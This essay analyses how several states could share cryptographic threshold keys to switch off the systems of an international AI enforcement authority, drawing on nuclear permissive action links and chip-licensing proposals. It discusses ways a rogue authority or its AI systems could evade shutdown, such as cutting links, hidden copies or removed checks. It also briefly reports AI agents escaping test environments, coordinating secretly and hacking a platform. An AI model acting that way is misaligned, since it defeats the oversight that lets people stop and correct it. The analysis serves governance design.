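# Joint Keys Over an International AI Authority: How States Could Share the Power to Switch Off Its Systems

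## What joint key control is and what it would be for

Joint key control divides the power to give a machine an order among several parties, so that the machine carries out the order only when enough of them act together. Banks use versions of it for vaults, and armed forces for nuclear weapons. States could set up an international authority to enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI), let it run its own technical systems, and use joint keys to keep the power to switch those systems off. No state could switch them off alone, and the authority could not prevent a shutdown once enough states agreed to it.

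States would want such a switch because an AI enforcer would have to be powerful. Training the most capable AI models usually takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes computing power a good point of control, because large installations are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, regulators can count them, and a few companies dominate their production. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how enforcement through chips might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what their owners do with them. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations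 on the chips) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Most international organisations depend on their members for money, staff and enforcement, so a government that dislikes a decision can often ignore it. An authority with controls inside the chips, its own data centres and its own AI systems to look for violations would depend on governments much less. If its members voted to dissolve it, its machines might keep running. It might also withhold chips from the governments that had voted against it.

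Supporters of strong enforcement acknowledge the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier research agenda by two of the same researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), rates four strategies on four dangers. It rates the risk under an internationally coordinated halt as "Low" for misuse, war and loss of control over AI, but "Mid" for bad lock-in, meaning a world stuck in harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. Today's light regulation also gets "Mid" for lock-in. The ratings are two people's judgements rather than measurements, but both favour the halt and so have no motive to exaggerate its drawbacks.

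States have reason to worry about the authority's AI systems as well as about officials who cling to power. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the authority's monitoring systems went wrong in a similar way, the states would need to stop them even if every official were honest.

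Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the threats that call for international cooperation. A strong international authority could reduce misuse and loss of control, but it could itself become a concentration of power.

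Joint key control would act on the enforcer, the international authority, whereas the shared switches described elsewhere in the literature act on AI projects. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. Sastry and colleagues list "multiparty control" as a way to prevent risky training runs.

### An example with nine states

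Suppose nine states set up such an authority and each holds one key. The authority runs a licensing service, which issues licences to AI chips and can suspend those licences. It also runs monitoring AI systems, which read reports from the chips along with other evidence and flag suspected violations. The licensing service and the monitoring systems run on computers in five data centres.

One day the monitoring systems flag a company in a member state for apparently training a model above the agreed limit. The authority's staff want to suspend the licences of the company's chips. How the nine states can respond depends on which of three powers they hold.

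### Authorizing, vetoing and disabling

*Authorizing* means the authority cannot act until enough states approve. Under a six-of-nine rule, the staff send the proposed suspension to all nine governments, and the licensing service carries it out once six have approved.

*Vetoing* means defeating one particular act. If a suspension needs six approvals, any four states can defeat it by withholding theirs. The founders could instead let a suspension take effect after two days unless a set number of states object. Either way, a veto leaves everything else unchanged. The monitoring systems keep running, existing suspensions stay in force, and the staff can propose the same measure again.

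*Disabling* means switching off the licensing service, the monitoring systems or the data centres, whatever proposals happen to be pending.

A veto works only on acts that the authority submits for approval. It therefore gives a government no protection if the staff stop seeking approval or the AI systems act without it. To stop a system that is already running, governments need the power to disable it.

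Disabling is also by far the bluntest of these powers, because it stops the authority's useful work along with the harmful. Depending on how the engineers built the licensing service, shutting it down either prevents all chips from getting licences, so ordinary users lose their computing, or lets every chip run without a licence, so the company with the forbidden training run can finish it. States may therefore want one threshold for suspending a company's chips and another for shutting down the whole authority.

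Rules about who governs an agreement do not determine who can disable its machines. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, and would limit the number of parties whose consent a change requires, so that the agreement stays flexible. This council could order the staff to shut a system down, but if the staff refused, whether the system stopped would depend on how it was built. Joint keys are meant to address that case.

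### Keys, signatures and thresholds

A *key*, in the sense that matters here, is a long secret number. Its owner uses it to make *digital signatures*, which work as follows:

1. The owner generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to hand out.
2. To approve an order, the owner's device combines the private key with the exact text of the order. The result is a short string of data, the signature.
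3. Anyone who has the public key can run a calculation on the order and the signature. The calculation succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for that text. Changing one character of the order makes it fail.

In a sound signature scheme, nobody can feasibly forge a signature or work out the private key from the public one. Engineers can therefore store a public key in a machine and program the machine to carry out certain orders only if their signatures verify against that key. This check requires no political judgement, and it works even if the person delivering the order is untrustworthy.

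A *key-holder* is a state, or an office acting for it, that holds one share of the power to authorize or stop something. Under an *m-of-n threshold*, an order takes effect only when at least m of the n key-holders approve it. In the simplest version, the machine stores all n public keys and counts valid signatures until it reaches m. With a 2-of-3 threshold, any two of the three key-holders can give the order, but none can give it alone.

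The *blocking number* is the smallest number of key-holders that can block an order by refusing it. If b refuse, n − b remain, and the order fails when n − b is less than m. The blocking number is therefore n − m + 1. It is two under a 2-of-3 rule and one under a 3-of-3 rule, where every key-holder has a veto. A key-holder that has lost its key or cannot be reached counts the same as one that refuses.

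For the nine states the numbers run like this:

| Keys needed for an order (m) | Refusals that defeat it (9 − m + 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 |

The two columns always add up to ten, or n + 1 in general, so each key added to the requirement makes an order harder to give and easier to block. If the order is to shut the authority down, a threshold of one lets any member do it alone, which joint control should rule out. A threshold of nine lets any member block the shutdown. The founders have to choose a threshold between these extremes.

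### What exists in December 2026

No international body has its own data centres, AI systems and chip controls for enforcing AI rules. So far, only components and proposals exist. Digital signatures protect software updates worldwide, cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret among several holders, and coded locks guard some nuclear weapons.

The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which covers work up to 2023, counts forty-nine proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven models, one of which is enforcing standards or restrictions. It leaves open even whether such a body should decide by consensus or by simple majority. Shared switches of some kind appear in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design for controls built into AI chips; in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which would divide control among states; and in AI 2040: Plan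 A, where the location of data centres matters.

Existing international AI institutions assess and discuss. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts and began a three-year term in February 2026, and China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with twenty-nine signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*).

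The latest talks have not changed this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After a November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said that the two countries' presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with the United States and the European Union objecting (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

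An authority with real powers is further off still. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was speaking at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses and has no incentive to bind them by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Shared keys would remove neither obstacle. At most, they might answer a different objection, that a government could never get rid of an enforcer it had helped to create.

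Wilkinson and colleagues also give a reason to work on the design before anyone wants to build it. They expect that rapid progress may come only after an AI crisis, and they urge governments to prepare treaty texts and shutdown protocols in advance. If they are right, states might create an authority within months and under great pressure. Negotiators would probably concentrate on giving it enough power and put off deciding how states could take that power back.

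### Three conditions for a joint off-switch

A joint off-switch over the nine-state authority would protect its members only if it met three conditions.

Enough states must be willing to use the switch. If a shutdown takes six keys, four governments can block it by withholding theirs, whether from conviction, dependence or fear. An authority that hands out chip licences can offer favours and threaten penalties, so the founders cannot assume that governments will judge its conduct freely. Governments may also be too willing to use the switch when the authority is rightly acting against one of their own projects.

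A shutdown order with six valid signatures has no effect until the computers in all five data centres act on it. A server without the signature check would keep running, and so would a copy of the monitoring systems in a sixth building that the states do not know about. Chips in the field also need some rule for what to do once the licensing service stops responding.

The authority must also be unable to remove the switch by changing its systems. Its engineers would normally write and install the software that checks the signatures. A single update could delete the check or replace the nine public keys, and a move to new equipment could leave the check out. An engineer could even disconnect the switch by accident while removing an old component to fix a fault, and the nine governments might not find out until they tried to use their keys.

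## Weighing two errors: a switch that fails and a switch wrongly used

An off-switch can fail when its owners need it, or it can work for someone who should not have used it. Armed forces with nuclear weapons have faced the same two errors since the 1950s, and the history of how they balanced the two is now partly public.

### The always/never dilemma

*Guarding the guardians* (Feaver, 1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, named the problem the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. Governments need weapons that work on command because an enemy that doubts they can retaliate may attack, but they also need to prevent unauthorized or accidental use because an accident, a thief or an officer acting alone could start a nuclear war.

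Measures that guard against one error tend to make the other more likely, as *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) explains with two examples. If leaders allow field commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own judgement, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but more people can start a nuclear war. If leaders insist on approving every step themselves, fewer people can misuse the weapons, but a strike on the capital may leave the whole arsenal without orders.

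The balance can also shift over time, because controls that look strict in peacetime may be gone by the time they matter. Arceneaux judges that Russia keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime but would probably deliver them to combat bases and remove the technical locks early in a crisis.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, though the law required them to stay in American custody. That November and December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases with Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist. At one airfield they found a young American soldier guarding nuclear weapons that German pilots would carry on their planes. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* recounts that Agnew asked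 the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons.

Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called the arrangement "just a token custody" in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962), a secret hearing held that September. He recalled that the inspectors had worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. Agnew had suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control.

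President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces would use. The locks, later called *permissive action links* (PALs), prevent anyone from arming a weapon without entering the right code.

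Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes a lock might serve, in rising order of difficulty. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political need for American control, stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or battle, or make the weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized them. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised troops. Defeating a capable thief would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with the lock.

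Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the combination. If circumstances demanded it, leaders could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, who would then be as ready to use the weapon as before. A coded lock therefore restrains the people next to the weapon only while somebody else keeps the code from them.

The military was wary of the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that they were useful in some places but that a device "hurried through" could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, or communications failed, troops might be holding weapons they could not use. His worry was reasonable, because the inspectors had found one base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Even the committee, which had urged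 the locks, saw no need for them on American ships, where no ally could get at the weapons.

Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds a political motive. Senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. The order actually came from worries about host countries and about bases that enemy troops might overrun.

Installation went slowly. Wiesner had reported that engineers could equip all the weapons in the European theatre by August 1964, and in March 1963 the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of other work. Yet in 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PALs. Installing the rest took about two more years. The armed forces came to accept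 the locks partly because the locks let them scatter weapons widely in a tense period, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy, and still keep control of their use.

### What a PAL does

The public record on PALs is thin but consistent on the main features. The lock interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm. Someone enters a code, a decoder inside the weapon checks it, and the circuit closes only if the code is right. The earliest versions were three-digit combination locks. Later models took six digits and then twelve.

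A six-digit code has a million combinations, which a patient thief could work through. Later PALs therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. If the limit were ten, a guesser's chance of success would be one in 100,000.

A thief might also wire around the lock. Designers responded by burying the lock deep inside the weapon, so that reaching it means taking the weapon apart. They also added a protective layer that, if broken, ruins the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Bypassing the lock therefore amounts to rebuilding the weapon, and a group with the skill and equipment to do that would have less need to steal one.

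PALs are only one layer of control. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), PALs in the present American system protect warheads mainly in storage and transit. For missiles in silos and submarines, crews unlock the PAL before mounting the warhead, and separate codes then control the launch.

### The dispute over eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks is about separate launch codes for the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since 1962. To fire one, the crew first enables it, which an officer quoted by the Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol, and then gives the command to launch. The argument is about the code for enabling the missile.

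Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, alleged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. By his account, crews had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had dialled in any other digit. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

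When a congressional committee asked about the reports, the Air Force replied that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also argued that enabling a missile did not launch it, and that a launch still required commands from two separate control centres, with codes that neither centre stored, according to a summary of the reply on the blog Commonplace Facts (2020).

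Blair (2015) cited documents in reply. In the 1973 technical manual, the normal setting of the code switches is 00000000, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 manual includes such a step. The reason for the change, according to the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, was that the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres to end their "independent launch capability".

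The manual alone does not settle the matter, because "normal" might not cover the minutes before a launch. For those minutes, Blair relies on the checklist and his own memory. The 1977 history is better evidence because it comes from the organisation he was accusing. It shows that before 1977 the crews already had the code that was supposed to restrain them, whatever its digits were. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a launch always took two centres. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted by Commonplace Facts, agreed with Blair's larger point that the Strategic Air Command resisted technical safeguards because it feared they would make the weapons harder to use.

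Blair had been pressing for real codes on the ground that terrorists might seize a launch centre. But according to his later account, which draws on the command's history, the command adopted them in 1977 because they suited its own staffing plans. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and so it wanted to let one officer sleep on duty. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, and a real code made up for it.

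The pressure to ensure that nuclear weapons can always be fired when ordered has outlasted the Cold War. Blair and colleagues warn that a president who orders a limited nuclear strike has good reasons to send a universal unlock code at the same time, in case communications fail later. Crews could then fire all their weapons without hearing from the president again. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines would first need days or weeks to return to port.

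### Four errors for an AI authority

The nine-state authority would face the dilemma twice over. Its enforcement should always work against a violator and never against anyone else. The states' off-switch should always work against an authority that has gone rogue, and never for a government that is about to be caught. Each of these demands can fail:

| Error | What happens | Who suffers | Can anyone reverse it? |
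|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | The authority does not stop a forbidden training run | Everyone the finished model endangers, and companies that kept the rules | Only until the training ends; afterwards the owner can copy and hide the model |
| Wrongful suspension | The authority cuts off the chips of a company that kept the rules | The company, its customers and its home state | Mostly; staff can restore the licences and pay compensation, but not return lost time |
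| Failed shutdown | States try to stop a rogue authority and its systems keep running | All member states, and first those that opposed it | Perhaps not; the authority can use the time to remove the switch or punish its opponents |
| Wrongful shutdown | States switch off an authority that is working properly, by mistake or to shield a violator | Everyone whom enforcement was protecting | The authority can restart, but nobody can undo what violators finished in the meantime |

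Wrongful suspension is the mildest of the four errors because its harm falls on few people and is largely repairable. The other three can cause permanent harm, so the founders cannot pick one error to avoid and accept the rest.

Requiring more keys for a shutdown makes the switch harder to misuse but also more likely to fail when it is needed. Suppose one of the nine states is sheltering the company with the forbidden training run and wants to blind the authority. If a shutdown takes three keys, that state needs two partners, and a rogue authority that wants to survive must persuade seven states to refuse. If it takes seven, the state needs six partners, but the authority needs only three refusals.

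Stronger enforcement catches more violators but also gives a rogue authority more power to abuse. Making the authority easier to shut down limits that abuse, but the authority may miss violations during any wrongful shutdown. Wrongful suspensions can also lead to attempts at a shutdown, because a government with no other way to defend an innocent company may ask friendly governments to help switch off the whole authority. A veto over single suspensions would give that government a milder remedy, though guilty governments would use the veto too.

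Some improvements make one error less likely without making the other more likely. Much of Lemnitzer's objection to PALs was about bad communications. With reliable links, commanders could have kept the locks and still received the codes in time. Reliable links between the nine capitals and the data centres would likewise make a failed shutdown less likely without reducing the number of partners a violator needs. The founders should make such improvements before negotiating the threshold.

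### When the default should be "off" or "on"

Sometimes the key-holders will give no answer, because the links are down or the governments cannot agree. The designers have to decide beforehand whether the authority's machines keep running or stop when this happens.

Cold War planners leaned toward readiness because they expected to have only minutes to respond. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis 2019) argues that the United States could now reasonably wait many hours to respond to a surprise nuclear attack, and should therefore put more weight on control and on avoiding accidents. More generally, a system can wait longer for proper authority when delay does less harm.

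Suppose letting the AI authority run for a day after it has gone rogue would do a hundred times as much harm as stopping it needlessly for a day. "Off" is then the better default once the chance that it has gone rogue exceeds about one in a hundred. The founders would have to argue from rough ratios because nobody could measure these quantities well, and the answer could differ from one system to another.

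Suspending a company's chips should require explicit approval in most cases. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so delaying a suspension by a day seldom matters unless the run is nearly finished. A monitoring program that can only read reports and flag suspects can stay on, because it does little damage by itself. The case for switching off AI agents is much stronger when they can act on outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke out of their testing environments.

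The licensing service is a harder case because the answer depends on whether the chips keep running without it. If they do, a violator gains from every shutdown, which is a reason to favor "on". If they stop, the violator's training halts with everyone else's and the motive to cheat largely disappears. But governments may then hesitate to cut off ordinary users even when they should, and a rogue authority could count on that hesitation.

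Either default also gives someone a reason to cut the machines' communication cables. If the machines stop when they lose contact, a violator can cut the cables to disable enforcement, but if they keep running, a rogue authority can do the same to prevent states from switching them off.

### Where the comparison with nuclear locks breaks down

A PAL locks a weapon that is not in use, so if the code never arrives, the weapon stays in its bunker. An off-switch removes protection that people are relying on at that moment, and a violator can exploit its absence within hours. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an unused arsenal also protects its owner by deterring attack, and Lemnitzer feared that locks would weaken that protection. Still, a locked weapon is safe for everyone nearby, and the authority has no equally safe condition to fall back on.

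The roles of the staff are reversed too. The Strategic Air Command weakened a lock because it might have prevented the missiles from being used. The authority's engineers would have an equally respectable reason to weaken the off-switch, even if they weren't power-hungry, because an accidental shutdown would interrupt the work they were hired to do. The nine governments might know as little about this as McNamara knew about the weakened lock.

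The two cases differ most in what counts as an authorised order. In the nuclear dilemma, a proper order comes from one chain of command, and the lock only has to distinguish real orders from false ones. With the AI switch, six valid signatures could still come from a violator and its friends. The nuclear literature has a smaller version of this problem, because a president's order can be lawful in form but irrational or badly informed. Davis would require an independent authority, such as the Secretary of Defense or leaders of Congress, to agree before a president could use nuclear weapons first. The nine states might similarly exclude the key of any government under investigation, but a rogue authority could then open investigations against the governments most likely to vote for its shutdown.

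## Choosing between permission to run and an order to stop

Key-holders can control a system in two ways. They can issue a *stop order*, a signed command that disables a system that would otherwise keep running. Or they can grant a *running permission*, a signed licence that expires, so the system stops unless they renew it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, relies on stop orders. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the bill would require large AI developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead prefers running permissions for AI chips, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip if its location is unknown and its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

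A government knows where a company's offices are and can punish the company for ignoring an order to stop. It can't enforce an order that way on a smuggled chip, and the nine states might have little power to enforce one on an authority that had turned against them.

### How each form counts silence

Suppose the nine states control the authority's monitoring systems with a threshold of five. Under a running permission, five states must sign each renewal, so if five refuse, only four signatures remain and the systems stop. Under a stop order, they stop when five states sign the command. Either way, it takes five determined governments to stop the systems, so the two forms look alike.

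Suppose three states go offline, perhaps because of a cyberattack, a coup or a broken signing device, leaving six that can still answer. A renewal or a stop order would each need five of those six, so any two states could stop the systems by refusing a renewal, or keep them running by refusing a stop order.

| Key-holders offline | Refusals that end a running permission | Signatures that make a stop order |
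|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | None; the permission lapses by itself | Impossible; only 4 can sign |

Suppose m of n states must sign and s of them are offline. If the system needs permission to run, an offline state has the same effect as one that refuses, so n − m + 1 − s refusals from the others end the permission. If the system runs until it is ordered to stop, the order still needs m signatures from the remaining n − s states, so an offline state has the same effect as a vote to continue.

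Adjusting the threshold does not solve this. The founders could lower the renewal threshold to two, so that ending the permission would still take five refusals with three states offline. But with all nine online it would take eight, so a rogue authority could keep its permission if only two states supported it.

### Sabotage, lost keys and stolen keys

The threshold determines how many capitals a saboteur would have to cut off. A violator can end a permission to run by cutting off five capitals, or by cutting off three and persuading two others to refuse. A rogue authority can make itself immune to a stop order by cutting off five, but under a permission to run it would have to coerce, deceive or steal to get the signatures it needs.

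A rogue authority is probably the more dangerous of the two saboteurs. It would have capable AI systems and control the buildings where a stop order has to arrive, and it might run part of the network that carries the states' messages. That favours requiring permission to run for the systems that the states most fear losing control of. A violator's attack on five governments would also be hard to hide, and the states could restart the systems once their links were restored.

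Damage to the keys themselves matters as much as silence. Petrie considers what would happen to licensed chips if an attacker destroyed the signing keys, stole them, or cut the chips off from whoever issues the licences. The same attacks would have nearly opposite effects on a system under a stop order:

| Event | Under a running permission | Under a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers destroy too many keys | The system stops and nobody can restart it | The system runs and nobody can stop it |
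| A thief obtains enough keys | The thief can keep the system running indefinitely | The thief can stop it at will |
| Communications fail | The system stops when its licence expires | The system runs until communications return |

To guard against lost keys, Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places and holding the keys in tamper-resistant devices. To prevent theft, he would require several independent parties to act together and would give different batches of chips different keys. In case communications fail, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a reserve. The backups partly undermine the protection against theft, since each one gives a thief another target.

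Longer licences also have a drawback. If a licence lasts thirty days, a rogue system can run for up to thirty days after the states decide to stop renewing it. A one-day licence lets the states stop the system quickly, but a network failure that lasts a day would also stop it. The machine also needs a trustworthy clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends clocks that resist tampering, partly so that owners cannot stockpile licences and use them all at once.

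The founders could use both forms on the same machine. If the authority blocked every message from the capitals, the machine would still stop when its thirty-day permission expired. A stop order would let five states halt it immediately, as long as messages still got through. But using both would add a second way for the machine to be shut down wrongly.

### A scheme with expiring rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, work through the problem of renewal for a system of rules built into AI chips. Each chip would come with a small *guarantee processor*, which checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can block it. A group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, would control the rules. In the basic version:

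1. The manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor when assembling the device.
2. To change the rules, all the approvers sign an update. A single refusal blocks it.
3. Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device counts it down.
4. If the owner has not installed a newer update when the time runs out, the device locks down.
5. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current one.

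The versions have limited lifetimes because an owner might otherwise ignore a stricter update. Aarne and Petrie would give the first versions perhaps a month, so that engineers could correct faults quickly, and lengthen the period as the software became more reliable. They might shorten it again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a variant in which the owner must also regularly obtain a licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. With a three-month licence, an owner could still delay a new rule for up to three months, but very frequent renewals would burden everyone who runs a data centre.

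An AI authority could require different numbers of keys for changing a system and for keeping it running. The nine states could require all nine signatures for new software but only five to keep the existing software running. One obstructive government could then block changes to the software but not shut it down, and five states would still have to agree to every renewal.

### Hostages and secret extensions

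Without the fifth step, any approver could halt the whole system by refusing to sign the next update. As the deadline approached, it could demand concessions from everyone whose chips were about to lock. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules. That approver could disable its rivals' chips by withholding its signature, while its own kept running. Even with extensions, it could block the update that would close the loophole.

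Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of an AI race between two blocs to estimate when breaking an agreement would be worthwhile. They give the value 1 to keeping the agreement, 1.5 to winning the race, and 0 to losing it or suffering a catastrophe, and they assume that an open race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Breaking the agreement first is then worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning, given that no catastrophe occurs, exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. A bloc might well have such a chance if its own chips worked and its rival's were locked. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed values, and falls to about 56 per cent if winning is worth 2. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements in which states only verify one another's conduct would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips, because a state that caught a cheater could respond at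 once.

Extensions weaken the hostage-taker but allow a different kind of cheating. Suppose one approver's signature is enough for an extension, and all the approvers agree on a stricter update after learning of a new danger. One of them could then secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres, because the devices there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

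With nine approvers, raising the number of required signatures makes cheating harder but hostage-taking easier. If one signature is enough, a single state can cheat, while hostage-taking requires all nine. If five are required, either abuse takes five states.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies for secret extensions, which designers could combine:

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
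| Require more signatures | A cheater needs more partners to extend the old rules | A smaller group can hold the system hostage |
| Have chips prove which version they run | Each chip sends signed evidence of its version, and cannot return to an older one after updating | A state can claim that chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre |
| Prevent double signing | A device holding the approver's private key numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting signatures | The details still need research |

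The first remedy works badly when there are few approvers. With three large blocs, a majority is two, so any two can make demands of the third by threatening to withhold an extension. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome this leverage, because a group could use it to get stricter safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits. The second remedy would work much better for the nine-state authority than for chips in general, because the authority's computers are in five known data centres, where inspectors could count them. The count would not reveal a copy in a sixth building, however.

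Aarne and Petrie mention a more lenient rule for licences that let a government switch off particular users, under which a signature from any one of several major states would keep a device running. Users would lose their computing only if all of those states refused to sign. The rule protects users well, but a rogue authority under the same rule could keep its systems running with a signature from one friendly government.

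### Falling back to a baseline

If permission lapses, the device could revert to a restrictive *baseline ruleset* instead of locking down completely. The baseline would permit some kinds of computing whatever the approvers do. Aarne and Petrie suggest allowing any work on small clusters of chips with slow connections to the outside world, and perhaps running models that authorities have already cleared as safe. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because later rules could not take these uses away.

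A good baseline would make a missed renewal far less damaging. If hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models, an approver that blocked a renewal would have less leverage, and the scheme might not need extensions. States might also accept rules passed over their objections if the worst result was a return to the baseline. Major powers would probably still object to an indefinite ban on developing advanced AI.

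*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if engineers find a security flaw in a baseline that nobody can revoke, they cannot fix the flaw without the users' cooperation. The level is also hard to set, because a generous baseline leaves little for the approvers to control and a very strict one is hardly better than a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie expect that early versions of the technology would have to do without a baseline.

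The nine-state authority might find a baseline easier to define, because its machines do only a few jobs. When a permission lapsed, the monitoring systems could keep recording evidence but lose the ability to contact other systems. The licensing service could still renew ordinary licences but not suspend any. This would disarm a rogue authority without cutting off everyone's computing. But a company in the middle of a forbidden training run would also keep its licence, so violators could still gain from a lapse.

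### When every holder has a veto

The idea of unanimous control over AI computing predates the scheme for expiring rules. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a "start switch", under which chips would run a workload only after all parties had cryptographically signed it. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They called the proposal speculative and thought only extreme circumstances might justify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the same arrangement as "akin to distributing a veto".

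Unlike a running permission, a start switch gives the parties no further say once they have all signed a workload, unless the designers break the workload into stages and require new signatures for each. That may be acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but a monitoring system has no natural end, so after a single approval the states would have no control over it for as long as it ran.

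Sastry and colleagues also warned that shared control makes it harder for one reckless party to act alone but may give "enormous power" to every party that can say no. They pointed out that giving many groups a veto has often blocked desirable projects, including ones that served the goals the vetoes were meant to advance. The voters also need enough information to judge a training run, and some of it may be personal or commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues hoped that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might help. The nine governments would have a similar problem at each renewal, because the evidence about how the monitoring systems had behaved would include the monitored companies' secrets.

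Other proposals relax the unanimity requirement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that chips could require signed messages from a certain number of governors in a larger group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists some versions that need approval from every government in a group and others that need only a majority.

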